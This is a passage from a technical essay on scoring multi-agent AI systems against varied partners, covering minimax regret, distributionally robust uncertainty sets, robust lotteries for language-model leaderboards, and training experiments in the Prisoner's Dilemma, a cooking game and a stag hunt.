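Herman Chernoff, another statistician, criticized Savage's rule in *Rational Selection of Decision Functions* (1954). He considered it a serious defect that removing an option nobody would choose can change which of the remaining options is best. Suppose an evaluator compares each agent with the highest-scoring agent in the test, and there are two partners:

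| Agent | Score with partner 1 | Score with partner 2 | Maximum regret without C | Maximum regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 9 | – | 8 |

Without C, the highest score with partner 2 is 7, so A's largest regret is 3 and A wins. Adding C raises that score to 9 and A's regret with partner 2 to 5, so B wins and C comes last. A developer could therefore help B by entering a bad agent that happens to score well with partner 2.

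In theory, evaluators can prevent Chernoff's reversal by comparing agents with the best response over all possible policies. Adding C doesn't raise that benchmark, because a policy that scores 9 with partner 2 was already possible. But evaluators don't know the true best response, so they have to estimate it. If they raise the estimate when a new agent beats it, as *JaxAHT* does, every other agent's regret with that partner rises too, and the reversal can still occur.

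Such a reversal can still be reasonable if the evaluator didn't previously know what was possible. Before C was tested, A's score of 4 might have meant that partner 2 was difficult. C's score of 9 shows that A was doing badly. The choice of which policies to count as possible is still arbitrary. For instance, the evaluator must decide whether the best response may use more computation than the agent, or know in advance whom it will face. If the evaluator publishes the benchmark score for each partner, others can at least recalculate the regrets when they disagree with these choices or find a better policy.

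Chernoff also objected that a tiny advantage in one state can outweigh a large advantage in another. Under minimax regret, an agent with a regret of 3.0 with one partner and 0 with a hundred others ranks below an agent with a regret of 2.9 with all of them. Measuring regret against the best response to each partner doesn't fix this. Only a summary that uses the regret from more than one partner, such as the average regret over a tail, would rank the first agent higher.

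### Harm that no policy could avoid

An agent can have zero regret and still do badly by its user, because regret leaves out losses that no policy could have prevented. It leaves out only those losses. Suppose an agent makes payments for people, and one of its partners steals $1,000 from anyone who deals with it. If every policy loses the same $1,000, the regret is zero. If the agent could have refused the deal, refusing would have been the best response, and the regret is $1,000.

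This is appropriate for comparing agents, since no choice among them would have prevented the loss. It is a problem for someone deciding whether to use any of them, because that person can keep the agent out of the situation altogether, an option the agent itself may not have. Suppose that in the running example, doing without an agent is worth 4 points with every partner. Counting this as an alternative raises the best attainable result with saboteurs from 2 to 4. Guarded's maximum regret also rises from 2 to 4, tying with Closed's, while Open's stays at 5.

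Reporting the score next to the regret helps show whether a low score is due to the partner or the agent. Closed has a score of 2 and a regret of 0 with saboteurs, so a better agent wouldn't help and the only remedy is to avoid them. Open has a score of 1 and a regret of 5 with exploitative partners, so its developers could raise that score by up to 5 points.

### Benchmarks that reward exploitation

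In ad hoc teamwork, an agent's best response to a teammate is also best for that teammate, because both receive the same reward. This doesn't hold in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly conflict and the policy that earns the most reward with a trusting partner may do so by cheating that partner.

Suppose honest cooperation scores 9 points with cooperative partners, but some policy could score 13 by exploiting them. The benchmark for these partners then rises from 9 to 13, and every agent's regret with them rises by 4, although no agent's behavior has changed.

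| Maximum regret | Open | Guarded | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable with cooperative partners is 9 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Best attainable with cooperative partners is 13 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Open now comes first and Guarded second. Open's maximum regret doesn't change, because its regret is 4 with cooperative partners and 5 with exploitative ones. Guarded and Closed have more regret under the higher benchmark because they didn't take advantage of partners who trusted them. The ranking by average regret stays the same, because all three averages rise by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

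An evaluator can respond by comparing agents only with policies that follow certain rules, such as never deceiving a partner or never leaving the partner worse off than if they hadn't met. This restores the benchmark of 9 and the original ranking, but the evaluator must again decide which alternatives to count, this time on ethical grounds. Bluffing is normal in poker and may be acceptable in haggling over a price, but would be fraud in a financial report.

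The restriction doesn't penalize an agent that breaks the rules. If a new agent cheats its cooperative partners and scores 13, its regret with them is 9 − 13 = −4. This negative number doesn't affect the maximum regret, but it lowers the average regret, which improves the agent's score. The evaluator therefore has to measure the harm to partners separately, for example with the partners' own returns, as Leibo and colleagues suggested for Melting Pot.

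## Distributionally robust scores

Averaging assumes that the estimated mix of partners is exact, while the minimum score and the maximum regret don't depend on how common each type is. Many evaluators know the shares roughly but wouldn't rely on the exact figures.

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule for this situation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The rule explains a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg described in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A person names a color, draws a ball and wins $100 if the ball is that color. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn, whichever color they bet on. No single estimate of the proportion in the second urn can justify this preference. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting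 on red must think the chance of drawing red from the second is less than 50%. The same is true for black, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

The preference makes sense if the person considers several proportions possible. If the share of red balls could be anything from 40% to 60%, the lowest expected winnings from the second urn are $40 for either color, compared with $50 from the first. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the person likewise calculates each option's expected utility under every probability distribution, or "prior", in some set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

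Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people follow this rule for some set of priors exactly when their preferences meet a short list of conditions. Under one of them, uncertainty aversion, a person who finds two bets equally good must find a coin toss between them at least as good as either. For example, tossing a coin to choose which color to bet on in the second urn wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50. Another condition, certainty-independence, is that mixing both options with the same sure outcome doesn't change which one the person prefers. The theorem derives the set of priors from a person's preferences, but an evaluator has to start by choosing a set based on evidence.

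When the priors are partner mixes, the set is called the *uncertainty set*, and the lowest average is the *distributionally robust score*:

robust score = min Σ qᵢ xᵢ, over all mixes q in the uncertainty set,

where qᵢ is the share of partner type i in the mix q and xᵢ is the agent's score with that type. If the set contains only the estimated mix, the robust score is the average. If the set contains every possible mix, the robust score is the minimum. Villin and colleagues used the set of all mixes for simplicity, but note that someone with an estimated mix could use a small region around it instead.

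If the actual mix of partners is in the set, the agent's average in use will be at least its robust score, but otherwise it may be lower.

### Common uncertainty sets

Most uncertainty sets contain all mixes within a certain distance, called the radius, of the estimated mix. They differ in how they measure distance. In the formulas below, pᵢ is the estimated share of type i.

*Total variation* is the share of partners that would have to change type to turn one mix into the other:

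½ Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ ρ.

With a radius ρ of 10%, an adversary can turn any 10% of the partners into other types. It does the most damage by replacing the best-scoring partners with the worst-scoring ones. Open loses 9 points for each partner replaced, so its average falls by 0.9, from 8.29 to 7.39. Guarded loses 8 points per replacement and falls to 6.20, and Closed loses 3 and falls to 4.67. The robust score is the average minus ρ times the difference between the highest and lowest partner scores, provided that partners with the highest score make up at least a share ρ of the mix.

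*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar set, based on contamination, for uncertainty about how the environment responds to a team's actions. The set also works for partner mixes. A share 1 − ρ of partners comes from the estimated mix, and the remaining ρ can come from any mix. These remaining partners replace all types in proportion instead of only the best ones, so the robust score is (1 − ρ) times the average plus ρ times the minimum. At ρ = 10%, this gives 7.46 for Open, 6.30 for Guarded and 4.67 for Closed.

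The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how easily an observer could tell the two mixes apart:

Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ) ≤ r.

If the divergence is 0.1, each partner drawn from q raises the log odds in favor of q by 0.1 on average. After 30 partners, the log odds have risen by about 3, so the partners seen are typically about 20 times as likely under q as under p.

The adversary's best choice is to multiply each share by e^(−xᵢ/λ) and rescale the results to add up to 100%. Low-scoring types therefore become more common and high-scoring types less common. The number λ controls how strong this effect is, and a smaller λ moves the mix further from the estimate. The evaluator can find the robust score without searching through mixes by solving an equivalent problem, called the dual, with only one unknown:

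max over λ > 0 of −λ ln(Σ pᵢ e^(−xᵢ/λ)) − λr.

For Open with a radius r of 0.1, the best λ is about 5.97, and the expression is 7.85 − 0.60 = 7.25. In the corresponding mix, the share of exploitative partners rises from 4% to 12.6%, saboteurs rise from 1% to 3.7%, and cooperative partners fall from 60% to 49.5%. Any other λ gives a smaller but still valid lower limit, such as 7.06 for λ = 10. The part of the expression before −λr is the entropic risk that Horwitz and colleagues used in training.

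The *chi-square divergence* compares the squared change in each share with the estimated share:

Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ ≤ r.

For small radii, the robust score is exactly the average minus √r times the standard deviation of the partner scores. The standard deviation is 1.94 for Open, 1.00 for Guarded and 0.30 for Closed. *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) gives a small-radius expansion in which all smooth divergences of this family behave like a multiple of chi-square. A Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.1 is roughly equivalent to a chi-square radius of 0.2.

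The formula with the standard deviation stops working when the radius is so large that some shares would have to be negative. Requiring shares to be nonnegative prevents an unfair penalty. The agent from the discussion of coherence scores 5 with half its partners and 15 with the other half. Its average is 10 and its standard deviation is 5, so subtracting two standard deviations gives 0, although it never scores below 5. The robust score with √r = 2 is 5, because no mix of these partners can produce a lower average.

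The *Wasserstein distance* also takes into account how different the partner types are from one another. The evaluator first assigns a distance dᵢⱼ to each pair of types. If tᵢⱼ is the share of the mix that the adversary moves from type i to type j, the set contains every mix that the adversary can reach with

Σ tᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ ≤ r.

Suppose the five types are in a line, in the table's order from cooperative to saboteur, one step apart. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move 10% of the mix by one step or 5% by two steps. Open does worst if all the erratic partners become exploitative, which lowers its score by 5 points per partner and its average to 7.79. Turning cooperative partners into saboteurs would lower Open's score by 9 points per partner, but each would have to move four steps.

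| Uncertainty set | Open | Guarded | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated mix only | 8.29 | 7.00 | 4.97 |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | 7.39 | 6.20 | 4.67 |
| Contamination, 10% | 7.46 | 6.30 | 4.67 |
| Kullback-Leibler, radius 0.1 | 7.25 | 6.43 | 4.76 |
| Chi-square, radius 0.2 | 7.42 | 6.55 | 4.84 |
| Wasserstein, radius 0.1 | 7.79 | 6.62 | 4.76 |
| All mixes | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The same radius means something different in each row, so an evaluator who reports "a radius of 0.1" also has to name the distance.

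### Types absent from the estimate

The Kullback-Leibler and chi-square formulas divide by the estimated share, so if that share is zero, any increase makes the distance infinite. Sets based on these distances therefore cannot give weight to a type that is absent from the estimated mix, but total variation, contamination and Wasserstein sets can. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, describes this as the difference between divergences that can "pop" a scenario into existence and those that can only "suppress" one.

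Suppose the evaluator doesn't believe saboteurs exist and counts their 1% as cooperative partners. Closed then has a Kullback-Leibler score of 5 at every radius, and Guarded's can't fall below 5, although Closed scores 2 with saboteurs and Guarded scores 0. The total variation score at 10% depends on whether the evaluator still lists saboteurs as a possible type with a share of zero. Guarded scores 6.27 if they are on the list and 6.77 if they aren't. The evaluator also needs the agent's score with each listed type. If nobody has built a partner of that type yet, the only safe assumption is the lowest possible score.

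*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) criticizes divergences for this sensitivity to the list of possibilities. It numerically compares a Wasserstein set with one based on Burg entropy, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the two distributions swapped. The worst distribution in the Burg entropy set was split into disconnected pieces, while the worst one in the Wasserstein set looked more realistic. When the distributions are over partner types, this advantage depends on whether the evaluator can assign sensible distances between types.

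### The shape of the set

An evaluator may have a particular change in mind, such as cooperative partners starting to exploit AI agents after hearing that some are easy to cheat. The uncertainty set could then include any share of exploitative partners from 4% to 30%, with the increase coming entirely from cooperative partners. Open scores 8 points lower with an exploitative partner than with a cooperative one, and Guarded scores 2 points lower. In the worst case, Open averages 6.21, Guarded 6.48 and Closed still 4.97, so Guarded now has the highest robust score.

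The largest change in this set moves 26% of the mix, so the total variation set with a radius of 26% contains all its mixes. In that larger set, Open scores 5.95, Guarded 4.93 and Closed 4.19. Guarded has the highest score in the smaller set but trails Open by about a point in the larger one, because the adversary can add saboteurs there, and Guarded scores 0 with them. Guarded doesn't have the highest total variation score at any radius. Open leads up to about 55%, and Closed leads after that. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Guarded leads at radii between about 0.7 and 1.5, because that set makes it harder to turn the rarest type into a common one.

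*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) explains such differences by calculating the worst-case sensitivity, which is the rate at which the worst-case average changes as the radius grows from zero. For total variation, it is the difference between the highest and lowest results, which is 9 for Open, 8 for Guarded and 3 for Closed. For smooth divergences such as Kullback-Leibler and chi-square, it is proportional to the standard deviation. Choosing Guarded over Open lowers the average score by 1.29 points and reduces the standard deviation by almost half, but it reduces the range by only a ninth. The paper recommends choosing the set according to which kind of sensitivity matters in the application.

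Robust scores are also limited for comparing two agents because the adversary picks a different mix for each, as it does for Open's 7.39 and Guarded's 6.20. The evaluator can instead look for the mix within the 10% radius in which Open's lead is smallest. Open's lead is largest with cooperative partners, at 2 points, and smallest with exploitative ones, at −4, so the lead shrinks most when 10% of the mix moves from cooperative to exploitative. This reduces it from 1.29 to 0.69, so Open has the higher average in every mix within the radius. This remains true up to a radius of 21.5%. Beyond that, Guarded has the higher average in at least one mix, even though Open still has the higher robust score.

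An evaluator can also calculate the lowest CVaR over a set of distributions, instead of the lowest average. *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-Averse Players* (Loizou, 2016) studies games in which each player judges a strategy by its worst CVaR over such a set. If the set has one member and the players only care about averages, these games reduce to the games of incomplete information that Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s. In the running example, if up to 30% of partners can be exploitative, the 10% CVaR falls from 3.4 to 0.9 for Open and from 5.0 to 4.5 for Guarded. It stays at 4.7 for Closed, which therefore ranks first.

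### Sampling error and future change

The estimated mix can be wrong because the evaluator saw too few partners or because the mix changes after the evaluation. These two errors call for different radii.

For sampling error, the evaluator can calculate the radius. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, give a formula for total variation. If the evaluator observes the types of n independently drawn partners and there are K types, the true mix lies within

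ρ = √(K/n) + √((2/n) ln(2/δ))

of the observed shares with probability at least 1 − δ. For five types and 95% confidence, the radius is 50% with 100 partners, 16% with 1,000 and 5% with 10,000. A radius of 10% takes about 2,450 partners. The evaluator only needs to identify each partner's type for this, so existing records may be enough. The formula doesn't cover errors in the partner scores themselves.

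A larger sample of last year's partners doesn't show how the mix will change. With a million partners, the sampling radius is only half a percentage point, but if exploitative partners then rise from 4% to 30%, the new mix is 26 points away from the old one. The evaluator has to estimate such changes from other evidence, like how much the mix shifted in previous years or how much people could gain by exploiting the agent.

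With total variation, the evaluator can add the two radii. If the observed shares are within 5% of last year's true mix, and next year's mix will be within 10% of last year's, next year's mix will be within 15% of the observed shares. This doesn't work for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, because the divergence between next year's mix and the observed shares can be larger than the sum of the two smaller divergences.

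Many researchers choose a set that contains the true distribution with 95% or 99% confidence. Gotoh and colleagues object that these levels have nothing to do with the data or the goal, and that there is no reason to expect decisions based on them to work well on new data. Their objection matters when choosing an agent, but a confidence level is appropriate for a lower limit on a fixed agent's average, provided that the mix of partners won't change.

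Another method starts from an acceptable score and finds the largest radius at which the agent still reaches it. With an acceptable score of 6 and total variation as the distance, the radius is 25% for Open and 12.5% for Guarded, while Closed is below 6 even at radius zero. If only cooperative partners can turn into exploitative ones, Open stays at 6 or above until exploitative partners make up 32.6% of the mix, and Guarded until they make up 54%. Someone who knows the application may find it easier to judge whether exploitative partners could reach 33% of the mix than to choose a radius.

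### Mathematical convenience and structured sets

Li and colleagues argue that most uncertainty sets are chosen for "mathematical convenience" and are hard to interpret, and that training a model for the worst case often makes it overly conservative. The standard sets do include some mixes of partners that an evaluator might have no reason to expect. In the running example, a total variation radius of 10% allows a mix in which saboteurs are eleven times as common and no other type becomes more common.

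Sets for games with many steps can be even more pessimistic. Qu and colleagues assume rectangularity, which means that the worst case can differ for every combination of past events and actions. They note that this assumption is common in the field and ensures a robust policy exists. But it lets the adversary replace the environment at each step instead of once per game. With 10% contamination per step, the adversary controls at least one step in 65% of ten-step games.

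Gotoh and colleagues partly defend worst-case methods. They argue that critics call these methods too conservative because the critics measure only the loss in average performance and not the reduction in sensitivity. They suggest plotting both for a range of radii and looking for the point where further reductions in sensitivity start to require large losses in average performance. The plot shows this tradeoff, but the worst-case mix of partners may still be implausible.

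Li and colleagues respond by restricting the set of distributions so that only attributes the evaluator has chosen may shift. Their score is the worst average over groups of at least a minimum size. They use it to evaluate finished models rather than to train new ones, so a pessimistic set can't make the model behave more cautiously.

They tested this on satellite images, where the task is to identify how people use a piece of land. Four models had nearly the same accuracy, 59% to 61%, on held-out images from the same period as the training data. One of them, trained with a method called invariant risk minimization, had the lowest average loss. But a model based on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, ranked best on the worst-group measure. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model reached 56% accuracy and the others 51% to 53%. On images from Africa, where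 all the models did worst, it reached 38% and the others 31% to 33%.

Selecting by this measure therefore gave the right model without any data from the later period, whereas selecting by average loss would have given a different one. But this result covers only one dataset and four models, and it supports the ranking more than the guarantee. Newer images can differ from old ones in ways that no change in the groups' shares would reproduce. The choice of attributes also mattered, since all the models looked much worse when Li and colleagues let the type of land use shift as well.

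They also allow softer sets that combine several group sizes. For example, averaging the ordinary mean and the 10% CVaR gives 6.00 for Guarded, 5.85 for Open and 4.84 for Closed. Each score is the lowest average over mixes in which half the partners follow the estimated mix and the other half follow any mix where no type is more than ten times as common as estimated. Li and colleagues show that such combinations are equivalent to the coherent risk measures, if needed with a worst case over the weights. A summary that meets the four conditions of Artzner and colleagues is therefore a distributionally robust score for some uncertainty set.

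A structured set can still be wrong. The set for exploitative partners gives Guarded a score of 6.48 because the set keeps the share of saboteurs at 1%. If cooperative partners become saboteurs instead of exploitative partners, Guarded loses 7 points for each one rather than 2.

### Partners close to the tested ones

All these sets change the shares of partner types that the evaluator has already tested or at least assigned a score. Real partners may also behave a little differently from the tested ones. Villin and colleagues' bound from the discussion of missing partners covers this case. If two partners are less than ε apart, the agent's scores with them differ by less than ε × T² × r / 2.

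The number of rounds, T, is squared because a longer game has both more rounds in which partners can act differently and more later rounds that each difference can affect. A different action changes the reward in the current round, and it can also lead the game to a different position, which changes the rewards in all later rounds.

The bound is a guarantee only if the evaluator knows that every partner the agent might meet is within ε of some tested partner. The agent's worst score in use can then be lower than its worst test score by at most the permitted loss. Its average score can drop by more than that, because all the real partners might resemble the worst tested one.

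In the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the permitted loss is 11.25 points. An agent that scored 11 with every tested partner would therefore not be guaranteed any points with similar partners. For regret, the permitted loss doubles to 22.5 points because the best response's score can also change. This is more than the game's maximum score of 15.

Part of the problem is that the proof gives a loose bound. The ε of 0.5 in this game means that two partners in the same position choose different actions at most 25% of the time. The probability that they have played identically is therefore at least 75% after one round, 56% after two and 42% after three. A round's reward can differ only if they have diverged by then, and by at most 5 points, so the expected total difference is at most 5 × (0.25 + 0.4375 + 0.578) = 6.33. This is much tighter than 11.25, but still 42% of the maximum.

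As a share of the maximum total reward, the permitted loss is ε × T / 2, so it grows with the length of the game. Keeping it to 10% in a game of 100 rounds requires an ε of 0.002, which means a real partner could depart from the tested one in only about one round in a thousand. Few people are that predictable, and an evaluator usually can't measure their action probabilities.

Covering every possible partner in the three-round game would also take more than 2²¹, or about two million, tested partners. A partner can face 21 histories: one before the first round, four before the second and 16 before the third. A tested partner covers only those partners whose probability of cooperating differs from its own by less than 25 percentage points after each history. Villin and colleagues met the condition only by drawing their new partners from the neighborhood of the nine tested ones.

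The bound is more useful with a Wasserstein set, which limits the average distance between tested and real partners instead of the largest. In this game, each unit of distance lowers the score by at most 22.5 points. If real partners differ from the tested ones by 0.05 on average, the agent's average score falls by at most about 1.1 points, even if a few partners differ by much more.

### Robust lotteries

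Khalaf and colleagues apply uncertainty sets to language model leaderboards. On LMArena, a website that publishes one, users compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The partners here are groups of users, and a model's result with a group is how often that group prefers its answer to a rival's.

Khalaf and colleagues assign each model a probability rather than picking a single best model. They start from a voting method called a maximal lottery, which sets the probabilities so that a model drawn at random wins at least half the time, on average, against any fixed rival. Because the lottery pools all users' votes, it can select a model that one group strongly dislikes. A *robust lottery* instead maximizes the lowest win rate over all rivals and all group shares within total variation distance ρ of the estimated shares. Setting ρ = 0 gives the ordinary maximal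 lottery, and setting ρ = 1 maximizes the lowest win rate in any single group.

In an example adapted from one in the paper, users compare three models. English speakers prefer model 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3, each 80% of the time. Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, also each 80% of the time. If 60% of users speak English, model 1 beats both other models in the pooled votes and gets all the probability in the lottery. But among Spanish speakers, it wins only 20% of comparisons with model 3.

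With ρ = 1, the robust lottery selects model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3, which guarantees a win rate of at least 40% against any rival in either group. The lottery includes model 2, even though it loses to model 1 in both languages, because it beats model 3 among Spanish speakers, where model 1 is weak. No single model can guarantee more than 20%, so a company can get the 40% guarantee by dividing its traffic between the two models, but an evaluator who has to approve only one model can't.

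Khalaf and colleagues grouped LMArena votes by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery with ρ = 1 divided the probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly chosen groups preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time.

As ρ increased, the worst group's win rate rose on votes held back for testing, and the best groups' win rates fell slightly. The gap between win rates on the data used to compute the lottery and on the held-back votes shrank from about 6% to about 2%. The pattern was similar on HUMAINE, a dataset that let Khalaf and colleagues group people by ethnicity.

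Robust lotteries also solve part of the problem of duplicates. A developer who enters several copies or weaker versions of a model doesn't change the probability that the lottery picks any other developer's model. The groups are harder to define well, because language was the only information about users in the LMArena data. The uncertainty set therefore covers a shift from English to Polish prompts, but not one from programmers to schoolchildren within the same language.

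## How choosing agents by each score changes their behavior

Besides comparing finished agents, developers use scores to train agents or to pick one of many candidates for release, so the choice of score affects how the released agents behave. A simple game called the stag hunt shows how large this effect can be.

### The stag hunt

Two hunters decide separately whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, so a stag hunter gets 4 points if the other hunter also chose stag and 0 otherwise. Either hunter can catch a hare alone for 3 points. Suppose 90% of partners hunt stag.

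| Partner | Share of the mix | Score for hunting stag | Score for hunting hare | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunter | 90% | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Hare hunter | 10% | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Hunting stag averages 3.6 and hunting hare averages 3, so a developer who maximizes the average gets a stag hunter. A developer who maximizes CVaR, the average over the worst share of partners, may not. At a tail level of 20%, half of the stag hunter's worst partners hunt hare and half hunt stag, so the CVaR is 2 for stag and 3 for hare. For any tail level α above 10%, stag's CVaR is 4(α − 0.1)/α, which reaches 3 at α = 40%, so the developer gets a hare hunter below 40% and a stag hunter above it.

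The lower quantile switches to stag at a much lower tail level, just above 10%, where stag's quantile jumps from 0 to 4. A distributionally robust score based on total variation selects stag up to a radius of 15%, because stag has the higher average whenever more than 75% of partners hunt stag. The minimum selects hare if any partners hunt hare, however few.

Minimax regret selects an agent that mixes the two strategies. A hare hunter misses out on 1 point with a stag-hunting partner, while a stag hunter misses out on 3 points with a hare-hunting partner. If the agent hunts stag with probability p, its regret is 1 − p with stag hunters and 3p with hare hunters. The larger of these is smallest at p = 1/4, where both are 0.75. This agent averages 3.15.

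The choice of score can also change the mix of partners. Suppose developers replace a fifth of the stag hunters with agents selected by CVaR at the 20% level, which hunt hare. The share of stag hunters falls from 90% to 72%, and developers who select by the average now choose hare too. If all developers switch to hare, everyone gets 3 points instead of 4, and no single developer can do better by going back to stag.

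### Three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Villin and colleagues trained agents to maximize their average score, maximize their minimum score or minimize their maximum regret, and compared the results. Their method alternates between improving the agent and adjusting the mix of partners it trains with. It gives more weight to the partners with whom the agent scores lowest when training for the minimum, and to those with whom the agent's regret is highest when training for regret. It keeps all partners equally likely when training for the average.

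In the stag hunt, training for the minimum would add hare hunters to the mix of partners as long as the agent hunted stag at all. Training for regret would settle on a mix with 75% stag hunters, so the agent would keep meeting partners with whom cooperation is the better choice.

The first experiment used the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier sections, which is small enough for exact calculation. In each round, two cooperators get 4 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The agent trained with nine partners:

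- one who always cooperates, one who always defects and one who acts at random
- one who cooperates until the agent defects, and one who defects until the agent cooperates
- two who copy the agent's last move and two who do the opposite, with one of each pair opening with cooperation and the other with defection.

The agent also played against a copy of itself, which brought the total to ten scenarios. The new partners in the table are the 512 random variants mentioned earlier.

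| Agent trained for | Average | Minimum | Maximum regret | Average, new partners | Minimum, new partners | Maximum regret, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Maximum regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Average | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Play with its own copies only | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
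| None (random actions) | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

With the training partners, each of the first three agents did best on the score it was trained for. The agent trained for the minimum mostly defects. It averaged 7.69, almost the same as the roughly 7.6 that the payoffs and list of partners imply for an agent that always defects.

The partner who always defects explains this. Against that partner, an agent gets 1 point for each round it defects and 0 for each round it cooperates, so no agent's minimum can exceed 3. To reach 3, an agent must defect in the first round, before it knows which partner it is facing, and keep defecting as long as the partner does. When such an agent meets its own copy, both defect three times and get 3 points each. Mutual cooperation would have given each of them 12, so the regret is 9.

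The agent trained for the average roughly cooperates until its partner defects. It therefore loses 1 point with the partner who always defects, so its minimum score is 2. The agent trained for regret is in between, with a minimum of 2.26, so it cooperates with that partner at most 0.74 times in three rounds, on average.

Villin and colleagues point out that training for the minimum left the agent facing only the defector, so it did not learn what to do with cooperative partners. They suggest that another agent could have the same minimum with a lower maximum regret and better results overall. In this game, however, any agent with a minimum of 3 has to defect against its own copy, so more varied training could not lower the maximum regret while keeping that minimum.

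With the new partners, the agent trained for the minimum also had the highest average, 8.34. Villin and colleagues conclude that training for the average does not ensure the best robustness to new partners. But the change in scenarios accounts for much of this result. By the paper's definition, play against the agent's own copy, which was this agent's worst scenario, is one of ten equally weighted scenarios in training and only one of 513 in the test. Without that scenario, the agent's training average would have been 8.21 instead of 7.69, so most of its rise to 8.34 comes from the scenario's lower weight and not from skill with new partners.

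### Cooperative cooking

The other experiment used the Melting Pot cooking game, in which both cooks get 20 points for every tomato soup that either delivers. Villin and colleagues used two kitchens and let each cook see only the area around it. They trained ten partners in separate groups of two to five so that each group would develop its own habits. The partners also differed in how much weight they gave to their teammates' rewards and to losses. The researchers tested the agents with ten more partners, made the same way from a different random seed. Each agent trained for up to 40 million steps.

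In the following table, each cell gives the average, the minimum and the maximum regret, in that order.

| Agent trained for | Training partners | New partners | Melting Pot's own scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 267 / 225 / 266 | 196 / 66 / 266 | 274 / 225 / 118 |
| Maximum regret | 232 / 144 / 231 | 172 / 65 / 248 | 207 / 149 / 187 |
| Average | 210 / 97 / 358 | 151 / 34 / 327 | 172 / 106 / 228 |
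| Play with its own copies only | 125 / 16 / 461 | 117 / 7 / 368 | 101 / 29 / 293 |

The agent trained for the minimum had the highest average everywhere, even with the training partners. Training for the average reached only 210, even though a policy that averages 267 exists and perfect training would have found it or a better one. The experiment therefore shows how well each training method worked within its budget, whereas the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment shows which policy each score would select if training were perfect.

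Villin and colleagues think that changing the mix of partners during training works like a curriculum. The agent practices more with the partners it handles badly, and the changes in partners lead it to try more kinds of behavior. The learning curves fit this explanation. Agents trained with either method that changes the mix learned faster, while in one kitchen the agent trained for the average still scored close to 0 in at least one scenario. But no experiment separated the two effects. Varying the mix without favoring the partners the agent handles worst would be one way to separate them.

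They also suggest that training for regret may have done worse than training for the minimum because some estimates of the best attainable score were too low. They estimated this score in each scenario by training a separate policy for 10 million steps. Where the estimate was too low, the agent would have had too little practice with the partners in that scenario. On Melting Pot's own scenarios, the agent trained for regret ended up with more regret than the one trained for the minimum (187 versus 118).

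Each result is a mean over only three training runs, so some of the differences are uncertain. With the training partners, the agent trained for the minimum leads the one trained for the average by 57 points on the average score, but the standard error of this difference is about 24, so the lead is not very secure. On Melting Pot's scenarios, the lead is 102 points with a standard error of about 22, which is much more convincing. The lead of 128 points in the minimum with the training partners is also much more convincing. The difference in maximum regret with the training partners, 231 against 266, could easily be chance. All three runs used the same partners, so the standard errors don't reflect how much the results would change with a different set.

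The minimum score fell from 225 to 66 with the new partners. Some of them may have been harder to work with, since every agent scored lower with them on average except one that trained with its own past versions.

Apart from the quality of training, the two games differ in how an agent can protect itself from a bad partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can defect, but this ruins its results with partners who would have cooperated. In the kitchen, an agent that refuses to work delivers no soup, whoever its partner is. Its best protection against a lazy or clumsy cook is to do more of the work and stay out of the way, which also helps with good cooks.

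### Risk-averse agents in a stag hunt and a kitchen

In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) train agents together with varying degrees of caution. Such training usually aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own behavior. The stag hunt has one Nash equilibrium in which both players hunt stag and another in which both hunt hare, so aiming for an equilibrium doesn't determine which one the agents will reach.

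The paper uses a *risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium* instead. Its players choose better actions more often than worse ones. They also judge their options as if the partner might depart from its usual behavior in the most harmful way, subject to a penalty on the departure that grows with its size. When the penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, this way of judging options is the entropic risk measure from the discussion of robust scores, applied to the actions of a single partner rather than to a mix of partner types.

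In their version of the stag hunt, two agents walk around a grid, pick up a stag or a hare and then meet to collect their points. If both bring stags, each gets 4 points, and if both bring hares, each gets 2. If they bring different animals, the agent with the stag gets 0 and the agent with the hare gets 2. The hares are near the starting positions, and the stags are in the corners.

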